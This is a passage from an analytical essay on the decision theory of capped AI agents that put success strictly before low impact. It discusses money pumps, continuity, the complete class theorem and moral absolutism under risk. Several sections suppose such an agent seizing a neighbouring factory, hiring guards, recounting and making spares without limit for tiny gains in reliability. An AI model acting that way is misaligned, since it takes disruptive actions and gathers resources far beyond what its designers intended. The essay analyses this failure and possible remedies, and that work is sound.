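The academic in the dean's office ended up with the same job and less money, whereas the capped agent ends up with 3 more units of impact and a guarantee that it values. In one case in a million, the trader also loses something because of the guarantee.

The principle that condemns the academic's choice, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, therefore doesn't apply. It forbids a plan that leaves an agent with its original prospect minus a payment when the agent could have refused every offer and kept the original. To condemn the capped agent, he needs a stronger one, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Suppose that:

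- an agent knows the whole decision problem in advance;
- by refusing every offer, it would keep some prospect;
- another plan is arbitrarily likely to leave it with that same prospect minus a fixed amount of something it cares about;
- it prefers the prospect without the loss.

The principle then forbids the agent from following the second plan. Gustafsson admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one about certain losses, but he still finds it compelling.

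The word "fixed" is essential. An agent that treats certain failure as equivalent to 1,000 units of impact will pay up to 1 unit to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk and up to 0.001 units to remove a one-in-a-million risk, so the fee shrinks with the risk. A trader may still profit from selling to this agent, as insurers do, but can't charge 3 units for a guarantee that will almost certainly never be used, whereas the exact version pays 3 units at any level of risk.

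No single trade, therefore, shows that the agent is at fault. An expected-utility maximizer that treated failure as equivalent to 10 million units of impact would also accept 3 units of impact to remove a one-in-a-million risk of failure, because that risk is equivalent to 10 units of impact on average. A trader who saw only that deal couldn't tell the two agents apart. The fault, if there is one, lies in how the agent is disposed to respond across an unlimited range of offers, most of which nobody will ever make.

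Another of Gustafsson's premises, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that a set of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation. He can therefore judge preferences by offers that nobody makes. This is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but a designer who worries about actual traders only needs to know whether anyone can sell the agent a reduction in its risk, and at what price.

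### Why no series of trades ends in a sure loss

Gustafsson explains in a note why he can't rely on the weaker principle. He describes a ranking called Stochastic Leximin, for which he cites an unpublished 2020 manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk, *Pumping Discontinuity*. Stochastic Leximin compares two lotteries by the worst outcome on which their probabilities differ and prefers the lottery that makes this outcome less likely. It is indifferent only if every outcome, or another equally good one, has the same probability in both. (The printed definition has "greater" where it needs "smaller". As printed, the rule would prefer a certain bad outcome to a certain good one.)

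Stochastic Leximin agrees with the exact version when there are only three outcomes: failure, messy success and clean success. Both first minimize the chance of failure and then, if two plans tie, the chance of messy success. With more outcomes, they can disagree. Suppose two plans are certain to succeed. One always has an impact of 8, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of an impact of 9 and otherwise an impact of 1. Stochastic Leximin chooses the first plan because it avoids any chance of an impact of 9. The exact version chooses the second because its expected impact is only 1.08.

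Stochastic Leximin satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and no series of trades can leave an agent that follows it with a sure loss. Suppose the agent knows every offer in advance and reasons backwards from the last, at each point taking the best option given what it will do later. Independence guarantees that improving one branch of a plan improves the whole plan, so the agent's later choices are the ones it would want from the start. The plan it follows is therefore at least as good, by its own ranking, as any other available plan, including refusing every offer. A sure loss would give it the result of refusing every offer, minus a fee, which it ranks lower than refusing, so it won't follow a plan that leads there. The same argument applies to the exact version.

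In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, the economist Peter Hammond (1992) reaches a more general result by a different method. He considers rules for choosing in every finite decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events, and imposes three conditions. The rule must cover all such trees. It must select the same options at a given point whether or not the agent treats the rest of the tree as a new problem. And if two trees offer the same lotteries, the rule must lead to the same ones in both. Hammond shows that these conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and that every such ranking meets them.

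Continuity doesn't follow. Hammond's counterexample is a lexicographic ranking of three outcomes. An agent with this ranking maximizes the probability of the best outcome and breaks ties by maximizing the probability of the second best. If the outcomes are success, clean failure and messy failure, this agent is the exact version, which here takes the place of the Lexi-Optimist. It can get through any finite decision tree without abandoning its plan.

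To exclude such rankings, Hammond adds a fourth condition, that behaviour be continuous as probabilities vary. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, uses an AI-written summary that Hammond endorsed to explain this as meaning that a small change in the odds can't make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable. The exact version fails this condition. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and an impact of 1, and another has a slightly higher chance of success and an impact of 5. The agent chooses the second plan if its chance of success is 91 per cent, 90.01 per cent, or anything else above 90. At exactly 90 per cent, the second plan suddenly becomes unacceptable.

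Gustafsson says his two pumps are similar in structure to Hammond's 1998 argument for continuity. Hammond's condition, which he calls "minor but necessary", is that behaviour should not jump, but it doesn't identify anything the agent loses if its behaviour does. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a strict priority will therefore accept the jump, since a strict priority has to produce one when the higher criterion reaches a tie. The pumps add to Hammond's argument by showing what the agent loses when its behaviour jumps.

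Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a lexicographic rule by allowing probabilities that are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. When a decision tree includes such probabilities, Hammond's conditions, together with continuity and one further assumption, lead to a lexicographic form of expected utility. The priority in this rule comes from the probabilities and not from a ranking of goals, so the result doesn't justify an agent that puts paperclips strictly before impact.

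*Expected Utility Without Assuming Continuity* (Bauch, 2026) replaces continuity with an axiom that requires enough ties. The exact version fails this axiom too. But the argument that rules out sure losses uses only the other three axioms, so a trader can't turn the shortage of ties into a sure loss either.

### A hundred fees

A trader can return with more offers, so the agent's loss may not stop at a single fee of 3 units. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.99 chance of success, and in each round the trader offers to halve the remaining risk of failure if the agent accepts 1 more unit of impact.

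| Round | Chance of success afterwards | Probability gained in this round | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | about 0.00001 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 minus about 8 × 10^-33 | about 8 × 10^-33 | 100 |

The exact version accepts every offer, even though the impact required for a given increase in probability doubles each round. After 100 rounds it has added 100 units of impact and raised the probability by less than 0.01. The last 90 units raised it by less than 0.00001.

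The expected-utility maximizer that treats failure as equivalent to 1,000 units of impact stops after the third round, because the third halving is worth 1.25 units to it and the fourth only 0.625. An agent that gives failure a million times that weight stops after the 23rd round, and an agent with any finite weight eventually stops. In principle, the exact version never stops. A program that stored its chance of success in the standard 64-bit format would stop after fewer than 50 rounds, but only because the hardware could no longer distinguish the new probability from the old one.

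This still isn't a money pump. The agent got something it wanted in every round, and it prefers its final position to its first. It would have agreed to all 100 rounds if the trader had described them at the start, and it would also have accepted a single deal that offered a risk of practically zero in exchange for 100 units of impact. The dean's trades look like exploitation because the academic with cyclic preferences accepted each step but would have rejected the sum of the steps. The capped agent would accept the total impact however the trader divided it up, though an observer may find that total absurd.

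A trader could promise an agent that if it accepts every offer in an infinite series, it will return to a 0.99 chance of success and still bear the impact. Each offer looks good by itself, but accepting all of them is a sure loss. Gustafsson discusses a trap of this form for ordinary agents. Someone who simply prefers more money gets a larger sum at every step, but has to hand it all back and pay extra if they never stop. He answers that an agent with foresight isn't rationally required to accept every offer, because if it expected to accept all the later ones, it would do better to refuse the first. The same answer works for the exact version, so infinite series provide no special case against agents that violate continuity.

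### If failure is infinitely worse

An agent that considers failure infinitely worse than any impact will not see the hundred fees as a mistake, because any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss is worth any finite price. Gustafsson anticipates this objection and replies that such an agent would have to pay any finite amount, not just a small fixed fee, for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances, which seems fanatical. The costs could indeed become very large in realistic choices. But he concedes in a note that infinite differences in preference may justify the fanaticism, and he concludes that his argument seems compelling only for agents that have no rationally permissible infinite differences.

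This concession affects every agent that the argument is meant to criticize. By Hausner's theorem, an agent that violates only continuity has a vector utility, in which the first entry takes strict priority over the rest, and in that sense the agent has infinite differences. The argument can therefore succeed only if some of those differences are irrational in themselves. No trade can establish that, so one has to consider what the agent ranks above what, and why.

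*Value and Unacceptable Risk* makes a similar point about the burden of proof. A well-off person may feel that a chance of an extra dollar isn't worth any risk of losing everything. The textbook reply is that taking the risk may well be reasonable if it is tiny enough, say one in 10^1000. Even if that is right, continuity is a requirement of rationality only if refusing the risk is unreasonable. Similarly, someone can accept that a sensible agent might ignore a risk of 10^-33 without accepting that an agent that pays to remove it is irrational.

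This defence works best when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Many people who reject continuity for sudden death or financial ruin would accept it when little is at stake. Stefánsson argues in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that some of them can't consistently do both. The argument applies to people who, when outcomes are certain, maximize some continuous value such as lifetime income. If their preferences are also transitive and satisfy a weak principle about trade-offs, they can't accept continuity in the low-stakes cases and reject it in the catastrophic ones.

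The exact version escapes Stefánsson's argument, but only because it violates continuity in the easy cases as well. For example, outcome A could be ten paperclips with an impact of 1, B ten paperclips with an impact of 1.1, and C nine paperclips with an impact of 1. The agent prefers B for certain to a lottery with a 0.999999 chance of A and otherwise C, because the lottery's expected count is 9.999999 and B's is exactly 10. It would still prefer B if the extra impact were 1,000 instead of 0.1.

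Few designers would defend that ranking on its merits. They put paperclips first so that the agent would do its job and impact second so that it would then stop, not because they thought a tenth paperclip mattered infinitely more than everything else the agent might disturb. An agent with these preferences can answer Gustafsson by saying that failure really is infinitely worse, but a designer who doesn't believe this can't give that answer.

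## Does such an agent choose dominated options?

The exact version never chooses a plan that another available plan dominates on the agent's two criteria, expected success and expected impact. If plan Y dominates plan X, Y is at least as good as X on both criteria and better on at least one. The agent therefore prefers Y, either because Y has higher expected success or because the two plans tie on success and Y has lower expected impact.

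The proof covers only what the agent believes about its plans. An agent that overestimates the impact of a good plan can still choose a worse one.

### Ties above the threshold

The threshold version has no such guarantee. With a 90 per cent threshold, the plans (0.91, 3) and (0.99, 3) both pass and have the same impact, so the agent is indifferent and may take whichever its search finds first. If it takes (0.91, 3), its chance of failure is 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, with no reduction in impact.

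Whether (0.91, 3) is dominated depends on whose preferences count. The agent cares only whether a plan passes and how much impact it has, so it has lost nothing by its own criteria. But the designer wanted ten paperclips, and another plan would have produced them more often with no extra impact.

A third criterion fixes this. When passing plans tie on impact, the agent takes the one most likely to succeed. Any plan that dominates a passing plan is at least as likely to succeed, so it passes too. The agent then prefers the dominating plan because it has either less impact, or the same impact and a higher probability of success. Plans that fall short need a similar rule. An agent that ranks them by either probability or impact should break ties by the other.

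The repair prevents the threshold version from choosing a dominated plan, which it could do before. But a real-valued utility function can no longer represent the agent's preferences, because every level of impact now has a better and a worse passing plan, as in Debreu's argument.

The third criterion also matters only when impacts are exactly equal. When the repaired agent is offered (0.91, 2.99) and (0.99, 3), it takes the first and gives up eight percentage points of reliability to save 0.01 units of impact. This is not the same fault, because neither plan dominates the other, but a series of such choices can leave the agent with a dominated result.

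The same tie-break works for the tolerance version if the agent compares every plan with the best one, but it doesn't work for the expected-value version. With a target of nine paperclips, that agent would choose the earlier long shot, which will almost certainly make nothing, over a plan with the same impact that is certain to make eight. Only the long shot's expected output meets the target, so the agent never applies the tie-break, even though the certain plan dominates the long shot once paperclips above the cap stop counting.

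### Paperclips above the cap

Suppose two plans are certain to succeed with an impact of 1, but one makes ten paperclips and the other twelve. The exact version is indifferent between them. The first plan is no worse in any respect that counts for the agent, and it gives the designer everything they asked for, although someone who wants as many paperclips as possible will think it wasteful. An agent that accepts a 91 per cent chance of ten paperclips when 99 per cent was available does not give the designer everything they asked for.

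A designer who would value the extra two paperclips should raise the cap. Breaking ties in favour of more paperclips would be a mistake, because the agent would then have a reason to keep making them whenever this didn't add to its impact. The third criterion should therefore be the probability of reaching the cap, not the number of paperclips.

### A finite weight that gives the same choices

For any finite set of plans, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can make the same choices as the exact version. Give each plan the score

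M × (probability of success) − (expected impact)

where M is a fixed positive number. The highest score goes to the plan the exact version would choose, provided that M is greater than the range of impact in the set divided by the smallest non-zero gap in probability.

This is because a plan with a lower probability of success than the exact version's choice loses at least M times the smallest gap. That loss is more than the range of impact, so no reduction in impact can make up for it. If a plan has the same probability of success as the exact version's choice, the terms with M cancel and whichever of the two has less impact scores higher.

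For plans A, B and C, impact ranges from 1 to 9 and the smallest gap in probability is 0.04, so the bound is 8 / 0.04 = 200. (Measured in expected paperclips instead, the gap is 0.4 and the bound is 20.)

| M | Score of A (0.90, 1) | Score of B (0.94, 5) | Score of C (0.98, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 42 | 40 | A |
| 100 | 89 | 89 | 89 | three-way tie |
| 200 | 179 | 183 | 187 | C |

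In this set, any M above 100 is enough. The bound of 200 is higher than necessary because it combines the largest difference in impact, between A and C, with the smallest gap in probability, which occurs in the closer pairs.

Letting the agent choose between plans at random creates infinitely many options but doesn't change the result. A mixture's score is the average of its plans' scores, so no mixture can beat the best of its plans.

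Economists use the same device to describe serial dictatorship, in which people choose from a stock of indivisible objects, such as rooms, one after another in a fixed order. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that maximizing a single weighted sum of everyone's utilities gives the same result, without a separate step for each person, if the weights are far enough apart.

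No single M makes the maximizer match the exact version on every set of plans. With M = 200, the plan (0.90, 1) scores 179 and the plan (0.91, 5) scores 177, so the maximizer chooses the first plan, while the exact version chooses the second. Raising M to a million fixes this case, but the two agents then choose differently between (0.90, 1) and (0.900001, 5). For any M, they choose differently between a plan with impact 1 and a plan with impact 5 if the second plan's probability is higher by less than 4/M.

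A designer who knows all the plans in advance can therefore replace the strict priority with a number. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly concede that a simpler scalar reward may be able to replace their lexicographic rewards when the environment is known and fixed. This is harder when the agent invents new plans, because one of them may be only slightly more reliable than the next best, and the M that worked for the old plans may then be too small.

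Suppose an observer records a thousand of the exact version's choices, each from a finite list. Some M works for each list, and the largest of these works for all of them. The record therefore fits an agent that satisfies all four axioms, and further choices can only raise the lowest M that fits. This means the observer can never confirm that the agent has a strict priority. The observer could refute it with a single choice if the agent turned down a slightly more reliable plan because of its impact.

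This gives another proof that no finite series of trades can leave the exact version with a sure loss. A maximizer with a large enough M would make the same trades, and it never accepts a sure loss.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald asked what all undominated decision rules have in common. In his setting, a decision rule prescribes an action for each possible observation and has an expected loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no greater in any state and smaller in at least one. A Bayesian rule minimizes average expected loss, with each state weighted by a prior probability. Wald's complete class theorems give conditions under which every non-Bayesian rule is dominated by a Bayesian one, so that every undominated rule is Bayesian.

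Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, note that with finitely many states, every undominated rule is Bayesian, and every rule that is Bayesian for a prior that gives every state positive probability is undominated.

*Complete Class*, a post on the foundations of decision theory, explains the proof with two possible worlds. One action is worth 2 in both worlds, a second is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. None of the three dominates another, yet no prior makes the first action best. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent may also toss a coin between the second and third actions. The coin toss is worth 5.5 on average in each world, so it dominates the first action. With all such mixtures available, the achievable results form a convex region. For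 any undominated point, one can draw a straight line with the region on one side and everything that would dominate the point on the other. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two worlds, and these weights serve as the prior.

The geometry is the same if the axes are success and low impact instead of two worlds, and the slope then gives M. The exact version also avoids options that are dominated in Wald's sense, if it assigns every state a positive probability. In that case, if Y does at least as well as X on both criteria in every state, and better on one of them in some state, Y also dominates X on the two expected values.

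With infinitely many options, an undominated plan may have no finite M. Suppose the agent can choose any impact i from 0 to 10, and that its probability of success is

p = 1 − (10 − i)² / 1000

which rises from 0.9 at no impact to 1 at an impact of 10. The exact version chooses (1, 10), and no plan dominates this one because no other is certain to succeed. A maximizer with a finite M of at least 50 stops at an impact of 10 − 500/M, which is 9.5 when M is 1,000 and 9.9995 when M is a million. It gets as close to the exact version's choice as one likes without ever making it, because the last bit of impact adds almost nothing to the probability of success.

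An agent that gave impact no weight would choose (1, 10) here. But if (1, 50) were also available, the agent would be indifferent between the two and might choose (1, 50), which is dominated. So there are undominated plans that no agent with positive weights would choose, and an agent that gives one criterion zero weight may choose a dominated plan.

Statisticians met the same difficulty when they extended Wald's results. The sample mean is an undominated estimate of the centre of a bell curve, but it isn't Bayesian for any prior. It is the limit of Bayesian estimates as their priors grow wider. Duanmu and Roy explain that the limits of Bayesian rules don't exactly match the undominated rules either, because some of these limits are dominated when several quantities are estimated together.

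*“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) closes the gap with lexicographic or infinitely small weights. It studies the welfare of several people instead of several criteria. It shows that, when the possible results form a closed, convex set, an outcome is undominated exactly when it remains after a finite series of rounds. Each round keeps the outcomes that maximize a weighted sum among those left from the round before, and everyone has a positive weight by the last round. The exact version is the simplest case, with all the weight on success in the first round and some on impact in the second. A single round also works if the later weights are infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Che and colleagues had to weaken the continuity axiom to get this result, because full continuity keeps all the weights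 within the same order of magnitude.

In statistics, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves a counterpart that does not need Wald's technical conditions. When rules can be mixed freely, a rule is undominated exactly when it is Bayes optimal among ordinary rules for some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight.

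A commenter on *Complete Class* gives an example that needs such a prior. An agent states a probability that a coin will land heads, and its penalty is the square of its error. Always answering zero is undominated, because every other answer is penalized if the coin lands tails. But an agent that gave heads any positive, non-infinitesimal probability would answer more than zero. *There are no coherence theorems* says the complete class theorem requires a positive probability for every set of circumstances. That requirement is too strong for this case unless infinitesimal probabilities count as positive.

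### What the theorems demand of an agent

None of these theorems requires an agent to have a prior or a set of weights in mind when it chooses. Another commenter on *Complete Class* objects that the theorems let an observer rationalize a result as the maximum of some weighted sum, but don't show that the agent reached it that way. For example, two parties may bargain and settle on an undominated deal, and an observer can work out afterwards which weights would have selected it.

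The weights can also change from one problem to the next. In the coin-toss reversal between A and C, for example, the threshold version's preference for A fits only an M below 100, while its preference for the mixture with C fits only an M above 100. Both choices are undominated, so the theorem can supply weights for each separately. By contrast, any finite set of the exact version's choices fits a single M.

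The theorems also assume things that a critic of capped agents might hope to derive. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Wald's complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a 2026 post, objects that the theorem assumes a utility function. Wald's setting does give every action a single numerical loss in each state, so his theorem can't show that an agent with two ranked criteria must merge them into one number. The 2026 post's own theorem leads to a series of utilities, each breaking the ties left by the one before, and the post counts an agent with such a series as an expected-utility maximizer.

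Avoiding domination is also a low standard, which Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser call "admittedly weak". An agent that always gives heads a probability of zero meets it, even after watching the coin land heads a thousand times.

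## How much will the agent sacrifice for a tiny gain in its primary goal?

The exact version will accept any finite amount of impact for any gain in expected success, however small. It will do this even without a trader like the one in the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, because there is always some chance of falling short of ten paperclips, and the agent can nearly always reduce that chance by doing more.

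### Exact ties almost never happen

The exact version uses impact only to break ties. If expected success can take any value in a range, two plans picked at random will tie with probability zero. A computer stores only finitely many values, so ties are possible but very rare. The standard 64-bit format has about 9 × 10^14 numbers between 0.9 and 1, so two plans whose success probabilities fall at random in that range will tie about once in 10^15 comparisons.

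Real plans aren't random, and two of them may differ only in ways that have nothing to do with paperclips. But an agent with a detailed model of the world will usually find a connection, and the more it knows, the fewer differences it can treat as irrelevant. For example, a lamp left on in the next room draws power from the circuit that runs the machine, which very slightly changes the chance of a fault.

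An agent that estimates success by simulation will see more ties, but only because its estimates are coarse. Suppose it simulates each plan 1,000 times and the plans succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Even if two plans are equally reliable, their success counts will match only about one time in twenty. With a million runs each, the counts will match about one time in 600. The second criterion therefore matters less as the estimates improve.

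In nearly every realistic decision, then, the exact version behaves like an agent with a cap and no second criterion. The main exceptions are simple simulated worlds, where several routes may reach the goal with certainty, and situations where the agent can no longer affect whether the goal is reached.

### One part in a billion

Suppose the agent could follow plan C, with a 0.98 chance of success and an impact of 9, or a new plan D, which takes over a neighbouring factory as a reserve:

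- C = (0.98, 9)
- D = (0.980000001, 1,000,000)

Plan D raises the probability of success by one part in a billion, which is worth a hundred-millionth of a paperclip on average. The exact version chooses D, and would still choose it if its impact were a trillion. An expected-utility maximizer that scores plans by M × (probability of success) − (expected impact) would choose D only if M were about 10^15 or more.

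If the agent never runs out of ways to improve its chances, it may have no best plan. Suppose it can choose any impact i from zero upward, and its probability of success is

p = 1 − 0.1 / (1 + i)

This starts at 0.9 and approaches 1 without reaching it. The maximizer stops at i = √(0.1 × M) − 1, beyond which more impact would lose more than it gains.

| M | Impact at which the maximizer stops | Probability of success |
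|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 0.999 |
| 10 million | 999 | 0.9999 |
| 1 billion | 9,999 | 0.99999 |

Under the exact version, there is always a better plan with a larger impact. A real agent would stop when it ran out of materials or search time, so those limits would determine how much it disrupted, and its preference for low impact would have no effect.

### Recounting and spares

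The agent that keeps counting its paperclips is an example of this. Suppose there are ten paperclips, the agent is 99.9 per cent sure it counted them correctly, and each recount catches nine in ten of the remaining errors. After n recounts, the chance of an uncaught error is 10^-(3 + n). That chance is never zero, so the agent always prefers another recount to stopping.

In practice, recounts with the same camera share its faults, so further recounts soon add very little. But the remaining doubt gives the agent a reason to buy a second camera, hire someone to count by hand and guard the bench at night. It will do any of these that increases its expected success, even slightly.

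Capping the goal at ten paperclips doesn't even stop the agent from making more. Suppose only sound paperclips count and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being faulty. If the agent makes ten, the chance that all ten are sound is about 90.4 per cent. An eleventh raises the chance of having at least ten sound ones to 99.5 per cent, and a twelfth raises it to 99.98 per cent. Every further spare helps a little, so an agent meant to make ten will make as many as it can. It would be indifferent to an eleventh only if it were certain about the first ten. If the designer asked for exactly ten, so that a surplus also counted as failure, the agent would have no use for spares, but it would have even more reason to keep counting its paperclips.

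### Moral absolutes under risk

Moral philosophers have long debated theories with the same structure, in which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Critics ask how someone following such a theory should act when it is uncertain whether the weightier consideration is at stake. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every available answer is bad.

One of his targets is a view that Derek Parfit suggested, on which no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor who holds this view must choose between a charity that relieves poverty and an art school that has some probability p of producing a new masterpiece. Huemer considers three rules:

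- The art school wins whenever p is above zero. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece, given enough training and pay, so all charitable money should go to art. This is absurdly demanding.
- The art school wins only when p is 1. Nobody is ever certain of producing a masterpiece, so the priority never applies and the theory becomes irrelevant.
- The art school wins when p exceeds some threshold. The donor may then meet two artists who each fall just short of the threshold, although supporting both would exceed it. Each gift is wrong by itself, whichever way the donor decides about the other, but the two together are right.

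The exact version follows the rule that Huemer calls absurdly demanding, with paperclips in the place of masterpieces.

A defender of the absolute rule might reply that it covers only things an agent can be certain about, such as its own intentions. The doctrine of double effect, for example, forbids intending to harm the innocent but sometimes allows harm that one merely foresees. Huemer answers that the rule still has to deal with probabilities, because people may be unaware of some of their intentions, and someone who intends to harm a particular person may be unsure whether that person is innocent.

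This reply works better for a machine. A designer could define the primary goal as sending ten commands to the paperclip machine, which the agent can confirm from its own records. Many plans would then tie on the primary goal, and the agent would choose among them by impact. But it would send its ten commands even if the machine had no wire. The agent checks the outside world only because it has doubts about it, so a goal that removes those doubts to prevent excessive checking also removes its reason to check.

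Another reply applies the threshold to whole series of actions, so that the donor has to consider the two gifts together. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Suppose an absolute ban on punishing the innocent allows some small risk, and judges convict only when the risk in each case is a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the total risk will far exceed the limit. An agent that performs millions of small tasks would face the same problem.

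Huemer's solution is to give up absolute priority. If a consideration has finite weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when it applies with probability p. For a capped agent, W is the rate M in the maximizer's score.

### Infinite penalties and negligible risks

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) defends absolute priorities against this critique. He imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. A higher limit would please passengers but might kill pedestrians, and the official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death. Lee-Stronach distinguishes three problems she faces.

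The permissiveness problem arises if she gives a death infinite disvalue. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a reckless option and a nearly safe one get the same score, and both are permissible. Similarly, if a designer wrote a program that valued failure at minus infinity, plans A, B and C and doing nothing would all score minus infinity. If the program then broke ties by impact, the agent would do nothing. An infinite penalty makes almost everything tie, which is the opposite of the exact version's fault.

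Lee-Stronach's solution is to compare options by lexicographic expected value, the rule the exact version already follows. Safety comes first and satisfaction second. In his example, raising the limit scores −50 on safety and 1 on satisfaction, while keeping it scores −0.1 and −1, so the official should keep it.

But the same rule leads to the low-risk problem. Suppose a higher limit would make pedestrians so alert that the chance of carelessness fell from 0.45 to 0.001. Lee-Stronach assigns carelessness a disvalue of 1,000 if the official raises the limit and 2 if she keeps it, so the expected safety scores are −1 and −0.9. The official must keep the current limit because of a difference of 0.1, however much the passengers would gain from a higher one.

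He replies that the official should ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities when she deliberates. His rule drops a possibility if it is much less probable than the most likely alternative. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, she ignores the 0.001 chance of carelessness, and raising the limit becomes the better option. The cut-off may vary with the situation. It should be the one that would give the best expected results if she followed it as a policy, given her limited time and ability. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory, for example, would make worse decisions even about safety.

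This justification is a poor fit for a capable machine. Lee-Stronach concedes that agents more capable than us might be able to handle extremely small probabilities, and that the low-risk problem would then return. A designer could therefore rely on his argument less as the agent became more capable.

The cut-off may also fail to remove the difference between plans C and D, depending on how the agent's model divides up the outcomes. If the model lists only success and failure, C fails with probability 0.02 and D with probability 0.019999999. Both are above the cut-off, so the agent keeps them and chooses D. If the model separately lists the event in which D would succeed and C would not, the agent drops that event because its probability is one in a billion. The two plans then tie, and the agent chooses C because it has less impact.

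Lee-Stronach's agglomeration problem has a similar source. The risk of carelessness on weekdays and the risk of carelessness at weekends may each be small enough to ignore, even though the risk of carelessness at some time is not. He answers that a moral theory has to specify which risks matter before anyone can list the possibilities. An official who cares about fairness might consider the risk to each group of pedestrians, and one who fears a nuclear disaster might consider only whether it happens at all. The designer of a paperclip agent presumably cares only whether ten paperclips exist, whatever the cause of a failure. That is a reason to list failure as a single possibility, but the agent then chooses D.

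### Abnormal risks

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, accepts Lee-Stronach's ranked values but tries to make the rule for ignoring risks less dependent on how one lists the possible outcomes. In his example, someone picks a pill at random for a friend with a headache from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. Suppose the rule ignores any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If poisoning is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, so the rule counts it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, so the rule ignores them all. If each painkiller is a separate outcome too, the rule ignores every outcome and leaves nothing to calculate with. Lee-Stronach's rule avoids this last problem because it compares outcomes with the most likely alternative, but listing outcomes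 more finely can still change which ones it ignores.

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would require special explanation given the evidence. He had proposed this for ordinary expected utility theory in 2024. If a sober driver in a car in good condition kills someone on a short trip to the pharmacy, there must be an explanation, such as a sudden blackout or tampered brakes. If someone picks a poisoned pill from a random pile, no special explanation is required, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Smith's rule therefore permits driving to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, but not giving the friend a random pill from the pile. Splitting an outcome into parts can't make all of it ignorable, because at least one part is as normal as the whole.

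Smith also gives a reason for ignoring some risks that doesn't depend on an agent's limitations, so it applies to capable machines as much as to people. A driver who treats every trip as a matter of life and death will never give a headache any weight, however much time there is to think. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* gives Smith's example of two routes to buy groceries. One passes diplomatic buildings, which very slightly raises the chance of a crash that keeps an envoy from urgent negotiations and indirectly leads to nuclear war. An agent that counted this risk might choose its shop on that basis alone, ignoring distance and prices.

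The rule would eliminate some of a capped agent's strangest behaviour. The agent could ignore the possibility that a thief had replaced its paperclips with replicas overnight. It couldn't ignore a camera's ordinary random misreadings, or a machine that turns out one faulty paperclip in a hundred, because neither requires special explanation. So it would still recount and make spares, even after the risk had fallen to one in a billion. Smith's rule only permits an agent to ignore abnormal risks, so a designer would have to require it to ignore them and give it some way to judge what needs explaining. Smith admits that the rule could in principle let an agent ignore an outcome that is abnormal but probable, which he finds troubling.

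In the same reply, Smith addresses the objection that someone who ignores a risk may choose a dominated plan. He suggests breaking any remaining ties by ordinary expected utility, with every risk included. A capped agent would have to apply this tie-break after comparing plans by impact. Otherwise, tiny differences in success would again settle almost every choice before the agent considered impact.

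### Putting a limit on the lesser value

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory by limiting the total value of the lesser good. In the version in Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing headaches rises towards 10 as the number of cures grows but never reaches it. A life therefore outweighs any number of headaches when outcomes are certain. But a donation with a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, while one that is sure to cure 10,000 headaches is worth about 5, so the donor should cure the headaches. The donor satisfies all four axioms, including continuity.

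It is hard to decide which benefits should count towards the limit. Suppose the donor receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, curing more adds only about 0.001, and the donor should now try to save the life. If the count starts again with each gift, the donor should cure headaches again. But then giving in instalments is worth more than giving the same sum at once, although it cures the same number of headaches. Lee-Stronach suggests that earlier gifts should count as long as the same people still have competing claims. Smith objects that any such limit means valuing different people's well-being differently.

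Armstrong has proposed a similar device for artificial agents. He remarks that expected utility makes anything ranked second worthless in all realistic cases. Hardly anyone would give up a billion euros for a one-in-a-trillion chance that somebody lives a microsecond longer, but a strict priority for life would require it. He suggests that the agent instead maximize the expected value of

W = U + (a/2) × tanh(V)

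where U is the quantity with priority, V is the subordinate one and a is a positive number that the designer chooses. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. The second term can therefore never vary by as much as a, so a gain of a in U outweighs any change in V, while a small enough gain in U may not.

To apply this to paperclips, let U = min(u, 10), V = −impact/10 and a = 1, and suppose each plan's impact is certain. Plan C scores 9.8 − 0.5 × tanh(0.9), or about 9.44. Plan D gets almost the full penalty of 0.5 and scores about 9.30, so the agent refuses it, as a sensible agent should.

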